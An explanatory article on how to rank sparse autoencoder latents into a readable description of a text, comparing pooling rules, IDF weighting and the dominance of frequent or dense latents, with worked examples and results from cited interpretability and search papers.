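# Ranking the Concepts in a Text with Sparse Autoencoder Latents

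## What is being ranked when a sparse autoencoder reads a text?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to find out what information the model holds about a text. It represents one of the model's internal vectors, a long row of numbers with no obvious meaning, by activating a small fraction of its thousands of units, called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as dogs or prices in the 1960s. Once the latents have labels, a list of the active ones can serve as a description of the text. The list is usually too long to read, so someone has to decide which latents go at the top, and that decision changes what the text appears to be about.

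Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model computes a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and revises it layer by layer, so in later layers the vector for "bank" also carries information from the surrounding words. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single unit that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction across many units.

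An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let *x* be an internal vector with *d* numbers, and let *m*, the number of latents, be much larger than *d*. An encoder computes an activation for each latent, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix is a pattern to match against *x*. The function σ sets most of the results to zero, including all negative ones. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in the model's own space, so an activation of 3 on a latent adds three times that latent's direction to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* until the reconstruction is close to the original vector across many examples. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should find, and the objective doesn't measure meaning. People observe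 afterwards that latents match concepts, some more closely than others.

Without a limit on how many latents may be active, the network could use all of them a little, and the list would be as unreadable as the vector. The older way to limit them is to penalize the sum of the activations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out that this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, which matters when ranking latents by activation. They instead used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Every vector then gets exactly *k* latents regardless of how much it contains, which they concede is probably not ideal.

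Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened the rule by applying it to a whole batch of vectors at once. Take two vectors and *k* = 2. If the first has activations 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the second has 3, 2 and 1, TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first and 3 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, 9, 8, 7 and 3, so the first vector gets three latents and the second gets one. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents per vector ranged from one to more than 80. A vector's list would otherwise depend on the rest of its batch, so after training they replaced the rule with one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in the training batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent during training and treats any activation below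 it as zero.

### Token-level and embedding SAEs

The equations are the same wherever *x* comes from, and researchers have applied SAEs to two kinds of vector. A token-level SAE takes the model's vector at each token. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and applied an SAE with 65,536 latents at every token. An embedding SAE takes a single vector, called an embedding, that represents the whole text. Search engines use embeddings because texts on similar subjects get similar ones. In an early example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts.

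The two kinds of SAE give different lists for the same text. A token-level SAE can show which word activated a latent, but it has to account for the words as well as the subject. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one on the token vectors of several search models, with 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active per token. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the latents into types, and agreed with all 500 classifications they checked by hand. About a third of the latents were lexical, such as one that responds to the word "bridge" in any context. About a tenth cover a narrow idea such as buying, and the rest cover a broad topic such as archaeology.

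An embedding model compresses a text into one vector, and an embedding SAE receives only that vector, not the token vectors, so less of the wording probably survives. This is an inference, since Clavié and colleagues sorted only their own latents. Some of the wording must still survive, because embedding SAEs also produce latents tied to a word, including one labeled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts".

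### The SAEs of Park, Kim and Ko

That last latent comes from Park, Kim and Ko (2025), whose *Decoding Dense Embeddings* provides much of the direct evidence on how to order a list of latents. Their embedding model, SimLM, turns a passage or search query into 768 numbers. They embedded about 8.8 million web passages and half a million training queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset for search research, then trained four BatchTopK SAEs to reconstruct the embeddings, with *k* at 32, 48, 64 and 128. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the embedding. They fixed every decoder direction at length one so that activations could be meaningfully compared across latents. A latent with twice the activation of another therefore adds a vector twice as long to the reconstruction.

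A list of latents can only describe what the SAE recovers, and these SAEs do not recover everything. Park and colleagues report a normalised error, the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always guessing the average embedding. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than guessing the average. They also tested the rebuilt embeddings in search. The search column below gives the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO test queries. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it is not among the first ten. The last column gives the rank correlation between the results from rebuilt and original embeddings on a second set of queries, TREC DL 2019.

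| *k* | Normalised error | Search score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.928 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.936 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.949 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.959 |

So the SAE loses between a tenth and a fifth of the variation among embeddings, and the search score falls by 10 to 20 per cent. The list leaves out this lost information entirely, so no weighting can recover it. Two other embedding models, TAS-B and GTR-T5, gave similar errors (0.21 and 0.20 at *k* = 32).

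These figures also come from reconstructing passages that the SAE had trained on. On two medical collections outside its training data, the rank correlation at *k* = 32 dropped to 0.89 and 0.81.

A fifth is hard to judge by itself, but Gao and colleagues offer a token-level comparison. When they replaced GPT-4's own vectors at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, although a more common measure put the same SAE's fidelity at 98.2 per cent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, also acknowledges that the set of latents is incomplete and that researchers lack rigorous ways to check whether latents capture the model's computations.

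Raising *k* improves the reconstruction but lengthens the list and makes the individual latents somewhat less coherent. Park and colleagues chose the version with *k* = 32 when they wanted people to read the labels.

### From a text to a list

Getting from a text to a ranked list takes four steps. Encode the text, which gives activations. Pool them, if there are many tokens, so that each latent has one number for the whole text. Multiply that number by a weight that belongs to the latent. Then attach the labels and sort. For a text of *T* tokens, the score of latent *i* is

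$$s_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{pool}(z_{1,i}, \ldots, z_{T,i})$$

Jiang and colleagues pool each latent's activations by taking the highest value on any token, while Clavié and colleagues add them up. An embedding SAE has only one vector per text, so there is nothing to pool. If every weight is 1, latents are ranked by raw activation. The common alternative is inverse document frequency (IDF), which gives a larger weight to latents that are active on few texts. Labels don't affect the score, so a bad label doesn't change a latent's rank, but it misleads the reader about why the latent is there.

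Sorting matters because the lists are long. With *k* = 128, the SAE of Park and colleagues leaves about 128 latents active on an average text. When they built a search index from it, they kept at most 65 latents per passage and an average of 64.73, so nearly every passage had at least 65 active latents. Token-level SAEs produce even longer lists. At 16 latents per token, a 100-token passage produces 1,600 activations, and although many are repeats of the same latents, the list is still very long.

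A reader will look at the top five or ten entries, and the ones below can be odd. Park and colleagues print an IDF-weighted list of 21 entries, evidently for a string of web links on curing a sunburnt forehead, various swellings and typhoid. The top five latents fit: they concern foreheads, genital anatomy, troubleshooting queries, lists of medical treatments and physical enlargement. Lower entries concern the town of Reston, llamas and mortgage foreclosure. Reston and foreclosure are probably there because of their spelling, since the links mention Restylane, a cosmetic filler, and the foreskin. The llamas are harder to explain. A reader who stopped at five would think the list described the passage rather well, but might not think so after reading all 21 entries.

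### Strength, distinctiveness and influence

The obvious rule is to show the most salient latents first, and "salient" can mean at least three things. It can refer to strength, which is how highly a latent activates on the text; distinctiveness, which is how well the latent sets this text apart from others in a reference collection; or influence, which is how much the model's output would change if the latent were removed.

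Weighting latents by IDF can reverse their ranking. One passage lists American incomes and prices in the 1960s, including the cost of a gallon of petrol, a new car and a new house. Among the latents Park and colleagues print for it, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" has by far the strongest activation, at 4.94, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" has an activation of 0.90. After IDF weighting, the benchmarks latent scores 5.80 and the definitions latent scores 0.00, because the definitions latent is active on practically every passage in the collection.

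Ranking by influence could pick a third latent, though this part of the example is hypothetical. SimLM outputs a match score between a passage and a query, so a latent's influence can be measured only for a given query. The query "what causes inflation" would probably activate the latent labeled "Economic inflation definition and causes", which is fourth in the passage's weighted list at 1.44. Removing that latent from the passage's vector might then lower the match score more than removing either of the other two. For a query about house prices in 1960, the most influential latent would presumably be different. Strength depends on the text, distinctiveness depends on the text and a collection, and influence also depends on what the model is asked to do.

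Measuring a latent's influence properly requires intervening on it. In the language model GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues switch off one latent at a time and compare the model's scores for every possible next token before and after. They wanted to see how widely each latent's effects spread, but the same procedure would also produce a ranking, with one extra run of the model per latent.

Park and colleagues come close to inferring a latent's influence from the list alone, without an intervention, when they explain a failed search for "which pathogen depends on living cells". SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the right passage, about viruses, outside the first thousand. They attribute the error to a latent for the immune system, which both the query and the wrong passage activate. In the wrong passage's own list that latent comes second (2.93), behind one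 for definitions (3.86), so here too the top entry is not the one they hold responsible. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the overlap between two lists, and the values in those lists include an IDF weight that SimLM does not use. Removing the latent from the passage's vector and recomputing the match would test the explanation directly.

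## How do activations on many tokens become one score per latent?

A token-level SAE gives each latent 100 activations on a 100-token text, most of them zero. Pooling reduces these to one score per latent, and the choice of pooling rule can change which latent ranks first even when the text, the SAE and the labels stay the same.

Four common rules turn a latent's activations on many tokens into one score. The maximum takes the highest activation on any token, so one strong response is enough for a high score. The sum adds up the activations on all tokens, so it increases with repetition as well as strength, and the mean divides that sum by the number of tokens. Binarised presence gives a latent 1 if it passes a threshold, often zero, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the activation's size beyond that. An embedding SAE needs none of these rules because its input is a single vector, though producing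 that vector involves a pooling step.

Suppose a 100-token text activates three latents. Latent A has an activation of 1 on 40 tokens, B has 6 on two tokens, and C has 3 on ten tokens.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 6 | 3 | B, C, A |
| Sum | 40 | 12 | 30 | A, C, B |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | A, C, B |
| Presence (above zero) | 1 | 1 | 1 | all tied |
| Sum of the five highest | 5 | 12 | 15 | C, B, A |

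The last row, a compromise between the maximum and the sum, ranks C first. So any of the three latents can come first under some reasonable rule, and the activations alone aren't enough to determine which one should. B might respond to the one word that reveals the subject, or to a word that happens to occur twice. A might represent the subject itself, or just a formal tone.

Researchers faced the same choice before SAEs with convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a sentence and pool the results. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes the maximum as the most common pooling rule and the average as the second most common. In tests on sentence classification, *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) found that averaging did much worse than the maximum on at least two datasets,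 and that keeping the five to twenty highest values also did worse. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of texture recognition in images, cites a theoretical argument by Boureau and colleagues that the maximum may suit sparse features. This is only weak evidence about SAE latents, because the filters learned to classify sentences with the pooling rule already in place, whereas SAE training usually involves no pooling.

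### Text length

Within one text, the sum and the mean rank the latents in the same order, because the mean divides every latent's sum by the same number. The choice between them matters when comparing scores across texts or applying a fixed cut-off. If the example text continues for another 100 tokens on an unrelated subject, the three sums stay at 40, 12 and 30 while the means halve. If the added tokens are similar to the first 100, the sums double and the means don't change. A sum therefore favours long texts, and a latent's mean falls when the text digresses.

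Adding tokens to a text can raise a latent's maximum activation but never lower it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a latent that responded strongly to one word on one page would outrank A. This may be why the maximum did badly in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which measures how script, wording, language and meaning affect the latents a text activates. With the maximum, the measurements clustered near 1.0 and no longer separated the test conditions from their baselines. The mean put the four effects in the same order as the last token did, but its results varied erratically from layer to layer.

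Jiang and colleagues use the maximum but don't explain why in the main text of their paper. They list their method of aggregating latents among the choices others could refine. All their texts are shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the service that ran the SAE, so the drift with length could distort their results only so much.

### The square root

Clavié and colleagues sum each latent's activations across tokens. They also tried the maximum and found it slightly but consistently worse for search, although they give no figures. They believe that repeated weak activations are evidence about a text, which the maximum discards. In the example, the maximum uses only one of A's 40 activations.

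They then take the square root of each sum. Ordinary search formulas use word counts, but a summed activation is not a count, because one token may add 0.3 and another 6. The square root shrinks large sums more than small ones. Tuning this transform and two settings of the search formula for each dataset improved search only modestly over the defaults.

The root can't change the order of an unweighted list, because the larger of two numbers always has the larger root. The sums of 40, 30 and 12 for A, C and B become 6.3, 5.5 and 3.5. It can change the order once each score is multiplied by a weight. Suppose B is the rarest of the three latents and A the most common, and the weights are 1 for A, 1.2 for C and 2 for B:

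| | A | C | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × sum | 40 | 36 | 24 | A, C, B |
| Weight × square root of sum | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | B, C, A |

The order reverses completely, and a little algebra shows why. For a latent with weight *w* and summed activation *u*, both non-negative,

$$w_1\sqrt{u_1} > w_2\sqrt{u_2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_1^2\,u_1 > w_2^2\,u_2$$

As far as the order is concerned, taking the root of the activations is the same as squaring the weights. On raw sums, B needs more than 3.3 times A's weight to overtake it. After the root, about 1.8 times is enough. Someone who combines the root with IDF is therefore giving rarity more influence than the IDF formula suggests. (The search scores of Clavié and colleagues don't reduce to this, because they pass the roots to BM25, a standard search formula that also limits the effect of repetition and corrects for text length.)

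When activations are summed, it also matters whether the transform comes before or after pooling. A latent with an activation of 9 on one token has a larger sum than a latent with an activation of 1 on each of eight tokens, 9 against 8. If square roots are taken before adding, the totals are 3 and 8, so the second latent ranks higher. The order doesn't matter when pooling takes the maximum, as in SPLADE, a search model that scores every word of a vocabulary against a text. SPLADE applies a logarithm to the score at each token and then takes the maximum, but the reverse order would give the same result because the logarithm keeps the highest score highest.

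### Which tokens to include

A pooling rule can also leave tokens out. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, match items that mean the same thing in different systems, such as the class "trainstation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another. The language model reads the name of an actual station followed by the class name, and does so up to 16 times with different stations. They then average activations over the tokens of the class name only. If there are *m* such readings, and *T_j* is the set of class-name tokens in reading *j*, the score of latent *i* is

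$$a_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} z_{t,i}$$

The station names still contribute because the vectors at the class name carry some of that context. When the item is the whole text, as with a computer program, the average covers every token.

One experiment by Yang and colleagues, on matching table columns, shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. The model read a column's name followed by one of its values, 16 times. Averaging over only the value tokens, instead of all tokens, raised the mean reciprocal rank of the correct match from 0.498 to 0.772. With IDF weights, the same change raised it only from 0.820 to 0.851, and F1, a second measure of accuracy, fell slightly from 0.630 to 0.608. The repeated name tokens probably bring in many latents that are active on nearly every column, which IDF would suppress anyway.

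The most selective option is to use only the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, only this position can draw on the entire text. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring it when selecting training examples by their latents. The measured advantage over the mean was small. Models trained on the selected examples scored 2.24 per cent with the last token and 1.96 with the mean on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 31.50 against 31.46 on a second benchmark. The last token's vector is also used to predict what comes next, so a list built from it may describe how the text ends as much as what it is about.

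### Averaging before or after the SAE

Taking the mean of activations is different from averaging the model's vectors first and running the SAE once on the result. Yang and colleagues tried the second method and report that it did not work, because it loses latents that respond to only part of an item.

The loss occurs because each latent has a raw match score, which may be negative, before the encoder's function σ sets low values to zero. Averaging the vectors averages these raw scores exactly. Suppose B's raw score is 6 on two tokens and −0.5 on the other 98. Encoding first turns the negative scores into zeros, so the mean activation is 12/100, or 0.12. Averaging first gives (12 − 49)/100, or −0.37, which the encoder then sets to zero, so B drops off the list even though it had the strongest activation in the text.

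That needn't be a fault if the purpose is to find broad topics. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains the SAE on averaged vectors so that its latents suit them. The reasoning is that much of each token's vector describes that token's position and the likely next word. These details vary from token to token and mostly cancel in an average, while a topic that runs through the passage remains. Training used about 1.58 million averaged passages in place of the 266 million tokens an ordinary SAE would have used, so each average covers roughly 170 tokens. Yang and colleagues gave averaged vectors to an SAE trained on individual tokens, so their failure isn't evidence against training on averages.

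Embedding SAEs also depend on pooling, which the embedding model does before the SAE runs. Many embedding models average their token vectors. Others train the vector of one special token, called [CLS], to summarise the text. *LMK > CLS* (2026) points out that averaging gives unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones. It finds that averaging does worse than [CLS] on short texts, where the important evidence may be in a few tokens, but works well on long ones. Users of an embedding SAE can't undo the pooling by reweighting latents, and they can't tell from the activations whether a latent reflects one striking sentence or a theme of the whole text.

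### Presence, and what suits a reader

Presence records only whether the text contains the concept. Jiang and colleagues reduce their maximum activations to presence when they compare datasets, but keep the full values for search. With a threshold of zero, the maximum, sum and mean all give the same result, since all three are positive whenever any token activates the latent. With a threshold of 1, however, all three latents in the example pass on their sums, only B and C pass on their maxima, and none passes on its mean.

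Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested presence for detecting toxic messages, harmful prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They summed each latent's activations over a text, used a threshold to convert the sums to ones and zeros, and trained a simple classifier on the result. This did about as well as the best version that kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token, although keeping the 50 strongest without converting them was sometimes slightly better. Their formula sets the threshold at 1, but their discussion describes it as zero. The difference matters for long texts because a latent with an activation of 0.1 on every tenth token has a sum that exceeds 1 after 200 tokens but not after 100.

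Gallifant and colleagues also argue that presence is easier to interpret, because a latent is either on or off. That may be true of a single latent, but presence alone can't rank a list. If every active latent scores 1, the order comes entirely from the weights, and with IDF the rarest latent ranks first even if the text barely activates it. A classifier avoids this problem because it learns its own weights. It also doesn't need a single score per latent. For example, *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which selects training problems for language models, keeps both the mean and the maximum, computes them separately for the problem and its solution, and adds the text's length.

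None of these comparisons had people judge which rule describes a text better, and there seems to be no published test of this. A rule that works for search may not work for a reader, because search adds up many small matches. A weak latent far down the list can still help find the right passage, but a reader who stops after ten entries never sees it. The maximum probably brings up more latents tied to particular words, since one strong token is enough, while the sum probably brings up more latents for themes that run through the text. The sum also favors latents that are weakly active on almost everything. If A has an activation of 1 on 40 tokens of every text in the collection, it will lead this list and many others, so the reader will learn nothing specific to this text from its high rank.

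## Why do frequent latents dominate an unweighted list?

A latent that is strongly active on nearly every text comes near the top of nearly every unweighted list. One that is weakly active everywhere stays near the bottom, and one that is strong but rare leads only a few lists. The "definitions" latent that led the unweighted list for the passage about 1960s prices is both strong and frequent. Park and colleagues report that its IDF-weighted score rounds to zero, so it must be active on at least 99.9 per cent of their 8.8 million passages.

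A reader who learns that this latent is active can therefore rule out fewer than 9,000 passages. With a latent active on one passage in a thousand, the reader could rule out all but about 9,000.

Frequent latents can also be strong because SAEs are trained to reconstruct vectors accurately, which requires capturing what the vectors have in common as well as what distinguishes them. The decoder's fixed offset can supply the average vector. But if the vectors also vary a lot along one direction, the SAE needs a latent for that direction on almost every input, often with a large activation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found such latents in token-level SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions,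 presumably because activations can't be negative, so one latent can cover only half of a line. One such pair consistently covered most of the direction along which the model's vectors vary the most, so one of the two latents is likely to be active whichever way a vector lies along it.

### How unevenly SAEs use their latents

The latents in the *k* = 32 SAE of Park and colleagues have a heavy-tailed frequency distribution, with a few active on a very large share of passages and most active on very few. If the SAE used all 24,576 latents equally, each would be active on one passage in 768. For one search index, Park and colleagues stored up to 24 of the strongest latents for each passage, and 11,709 latents, fewer than half of the total, appeared in the index.

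Researchers often compare such distributions with Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies. According to this law, the *r*-th most common word in a large collection appears about 1/*r* times as often as the most common one. If the commonest word appears 60,000 times, the second appears about 30,000 times and the hundredth about 600. A more general form, known as a power law, is

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

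where *C* is the frequency of the commonest item and α is about 1 for English words. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graph is a straight line with slope −α.

Clavié and colleagues plotted the frequencies of their latents across MS MARCO. The curve was roughly Zipfian with a saturated head, a group of latents that are active almost everywhere. Below the head, frequencies fell less steeply than those of words. SPLADE, the search model that scores a fixed vocabulary, had no such dominant entries.

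Some flattening at the top is unavoidable in an SAE of this size. Each token activates 16 of the 32,768 latents, so the latents' frequencies per token have to add up to 16. Under Zipf's law with α = 1, they would add up to

$$C\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{32768}\right) \approx 10.97\,C$$

This makes *C* about 1.46, so the commonest latent would have to be active on 146 per cent of tokens. Counting texts instead of tokens flattens the top further. If a latent is active on a share *p* of tokens, and its activations fall on tokens at random, the share of *T*-token texts on which it is active at least once is

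$$1 - (1 - p)^{T}$$

At 100 tokens per text, a latent that is active on 1 per cent of tokens appears in 63 per cent of texts, and one that is active on 3 per cent appears in 95 per cent. In this idealised SAE, about 50 latents reach 3 per cent, which is more than enough to fill a top-ten list. Real activations cluster in certain texts, so the number of latents that appear in at least 95 per cent of texts is probably smaller. Sun and colleagues define a dense latent as one that is active on at least a tenth of tokens, and such a latent would still appear in practically every text of this length.

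Other token-level SAEs show a similar pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured latent frequencies in three TopK SAEs of different sizes on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the range, the frequencies followed a power law with α between 1.00 and 1.20, but the rarest latents were rarer than the law predicts. The small sample may explain part of that drop, since 100,000 tokens are too few to measure a latent that is active once in a million. The power law fit only fairly well (R² between 0.87 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). Because the latents are sorted by frequency, the curve has to fall, and many skewed distributions would fit about as well.

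*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested SAEs that limit how many tokens each latent may be active on. Limits that followed Zipf's law preserved the language model's performance better than equal limits did, by more than 10 per cent on a measure called loss recovered, so uneven limits seem to help reconstruction. The paper suggests that latents follow Zipf's law for much the same reason as words do, but gives no explicit mechanism.

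*Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) also provides evidence from images. It applies an SAE with 18,432 latents to each of 729 patches per image and sums the activations. Power laws fitted to seven image collections, including birds, cars and food, had α between 1.20 and 2.32 and R² between 0.92 and 0.97. Only 0.25 to 1.83 per cent of the latents in use were active on more than half the images.

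Han and colleagues calculated these figures after a filter that kept only the 16 latents with the largest sums in each image, out of about 3,100 active ones. With 16 places per image, no more than 31 latents can be active on over half the images, so the small head is partly a result of the filter. Before the filter, an average image activated 17 per cent of all latents, so many more latents were probably common. The filter may also explain why α is higher here than for words, while the curve of Clavié and colleagues is less steep than the one for words. A latent that is often weakly active loses most of its count when only the top 16 remain.

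### Words, style and abstractions

Clavié et al. and Han et al. both compare the most frequent latents to stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that search engines have traditionally ignored. The comparison fits latents that respond to a common word or word form. For example, a latent that responds to "in" may have an accurate label, but the reader learns from it only that the text contains that word.

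Other frequent latents respond to grammar, to a token's position or to the style of a text. One that Park and colleagues label as fact-based encyclopedic prose is active on about 17 per cent of passages, judging from its scores with and without IDF. Its activations are informative if the collection mixes encyclopedia articles with recipes and forum posts, but the same activations would be useless in a collection of encyclopedia articles.

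Abstract latents such as "definitions" are harder to interpret. A latent that is active on 99.9 per cent of web passages can't be detecting definitions in any ordinary sense. Its label probably describes only the passages that activate it most strongly, because the labelling model was given those passages. Park and colleagues say that frequent latents tend to be more abstract and less interpretable. They give examples but don't measure how interpretability changes with frequency.

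Studying latents in groups doesn't remove the overlap between grammar and content. In *An Analysis of Co-occurring Clusters Focusing on Topic Features of Documents*, Kato and Kobayashi (2025) grouped latents that tend to be active together and found that the groups were broadly either grammatical or conceptual. They then regrouped only the latents whose frequency depended strongly on a document's topic. Even then, the groups matched topics consistently but only to a limited extent.

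In the census by Clavié and colleagues, about a third of the latents were lexical and most of the rest were topical. These proportions don't measure how common each kind is in a list, because the census counts each latent once, however often it is active, and has no category for grammar, position or style. In the idealised SAE above, the most frequent 1 per cent of latents would account for nearly 60 per cent of all activations. A type of latent that makes up 1 per cent of the dictionary could therefore fill most of the list a reader sees.

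Frequent latents may still help tell texts apart. Clavié and colleagues deleted the most frequent ones and measured search quality on MS MARCO with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. The last column below shows each additional loss in nDCG@10 divided by the number of additional latents deleted.

| Latents deleted | nDCG@10 | Added loss per 100 latents |
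|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4095 | – |
| 327 (top 1%) | 0.4053 | 0.0013 |
| 1,638 (top 5%) | 0.3904 | 0.0011 |
| 3,276 (top 10%) | 0.3755 | 0.0009 |

They conclude that the most saturated latents do little to distinguish passages and that the other frequent latents do more. But deleting the top 1 per cent did slightly more harm per latent than deleting those below it, even though BM25 gives frequent latents low weights. Perhaps only a few of the 327 latents in that top 1 per cent are saturated. A latent may also vary in strength between texts even when it is present in all of them.

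### Common tokens in the training data

The training data helps to determine which latents an SAE has in the first place. An ordinary token-level SAE learns by reducing its average squared error over all training tokens. Grouping the tokens by type gives

$$L = \sum_{t} p(t)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \mid t\,\right]$$

where *p(t)* is the share of training tokens that are token *t*. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the tokens and "recipe" 0.005 per cent, reducing the error on "the" is worth a thousand times as much as the same reduction on "recipe". The SAE therefore has a strong incentive to devote latents to common tokens.

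In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue, mainly from a public SAE for GPT-2 small, that SAEs memorise common tokens and short phrases. An SAE can reduce much of its error this way because the model's vectors depend heavily on nearby words. Throughout GPT-2 small, the vector computed from only the last three tokens was generally close to the one computed from the whole text. Consistent with this explanation, more common tokens had smaller reconstruction errors and activated fewer latents. Less common tokens tended to share a latent with tokens of similar meaning.

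Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that between 35 and 45 per cent of the latents reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. To see which latents need no context, they gave the model one token at a time, and 76 per cent of the latents at layer 8 responded to at least one token. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings when they examined them.

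However, a latent for a single token isn't always a frequent latent. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 latents of a layer-8 SAE by hand, and nine of them responded to one token each, including "in", "With", "recipe" and "Pier". The latent for "in" would be active on most texts that aren't very short, but the one for "Pier" would be active on very few. Token imbalance produces many single-token latents in the dictionary, but only those for very common words repeatedly appear in lists.

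Their remedy is to give the SAE a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The SAE no longer needs latents to reproduce the token itself, so the latents can represent the context. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5 per cent of latents responded to any single token, and reconstruction was as good as in ordinary SAEs with about 25 per cent fewer active latents. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated latents blind, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meanings, and the average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. They scored only 20 latents per SAE, and the public SAE they had criticised got 2.5, so the evidence that meanings became richer is preliminary.

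This explanation doesn't apply directly to the SAEs of Park and colleagues, whose training examples are whole passages. The formula still applies if *t* stands for a type of passage instead of a token. MS MARCO probably contains many passages that explain or define something, because its passages are meant to answer search queries. That would push the SAE toward representing explanatory prose well, but nobody seems to have tested whether this produced the "definitions" latent.

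### What dense latents do in the model

Some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to get rid of dense latents. Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents are a fault of the training, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens and found the directions that its dense latents cover. They then removed those directions from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents instead. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

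Sun and colleagues report that the second SAE learned "virtually no dense latents", although they show the distributions in a graph and give no counts. The third SAE had far more. This suggests that dense latents depend on the data and not just on the training method. Longer training didn't remove them, and their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment is good evidence that the dense signal is present in the model's vectors, but it doesn't show that the model uses that signal. The comparison is also imperfect because, although the third SAE lost the directions of equally many latents, those directions probably accounted for much less of the variation in the vectors.

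To find out what the signal is, Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, using public SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in this particular text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
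| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder pattern lies in the ten directions that affect output least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activation with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
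| PCA | The direction in which the vectors vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Dense latents for word class and for position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle, and alphabet latents become dense only at the end. A list built from a late layer may therefore contain frequent latents that describe the word the model is about to predict. At layer 25, 21 dense alphabet latents make up 20 per cent of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. They are well under 1 per cent of the dictionary, but each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they supply more than ten active latents per token on average.

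Context-binding latents are the most awkward to rank. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model by adding one latent's direction while the model continued a text, and a language model judged whether the new passage resembled passages that had activated that latent. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when those passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

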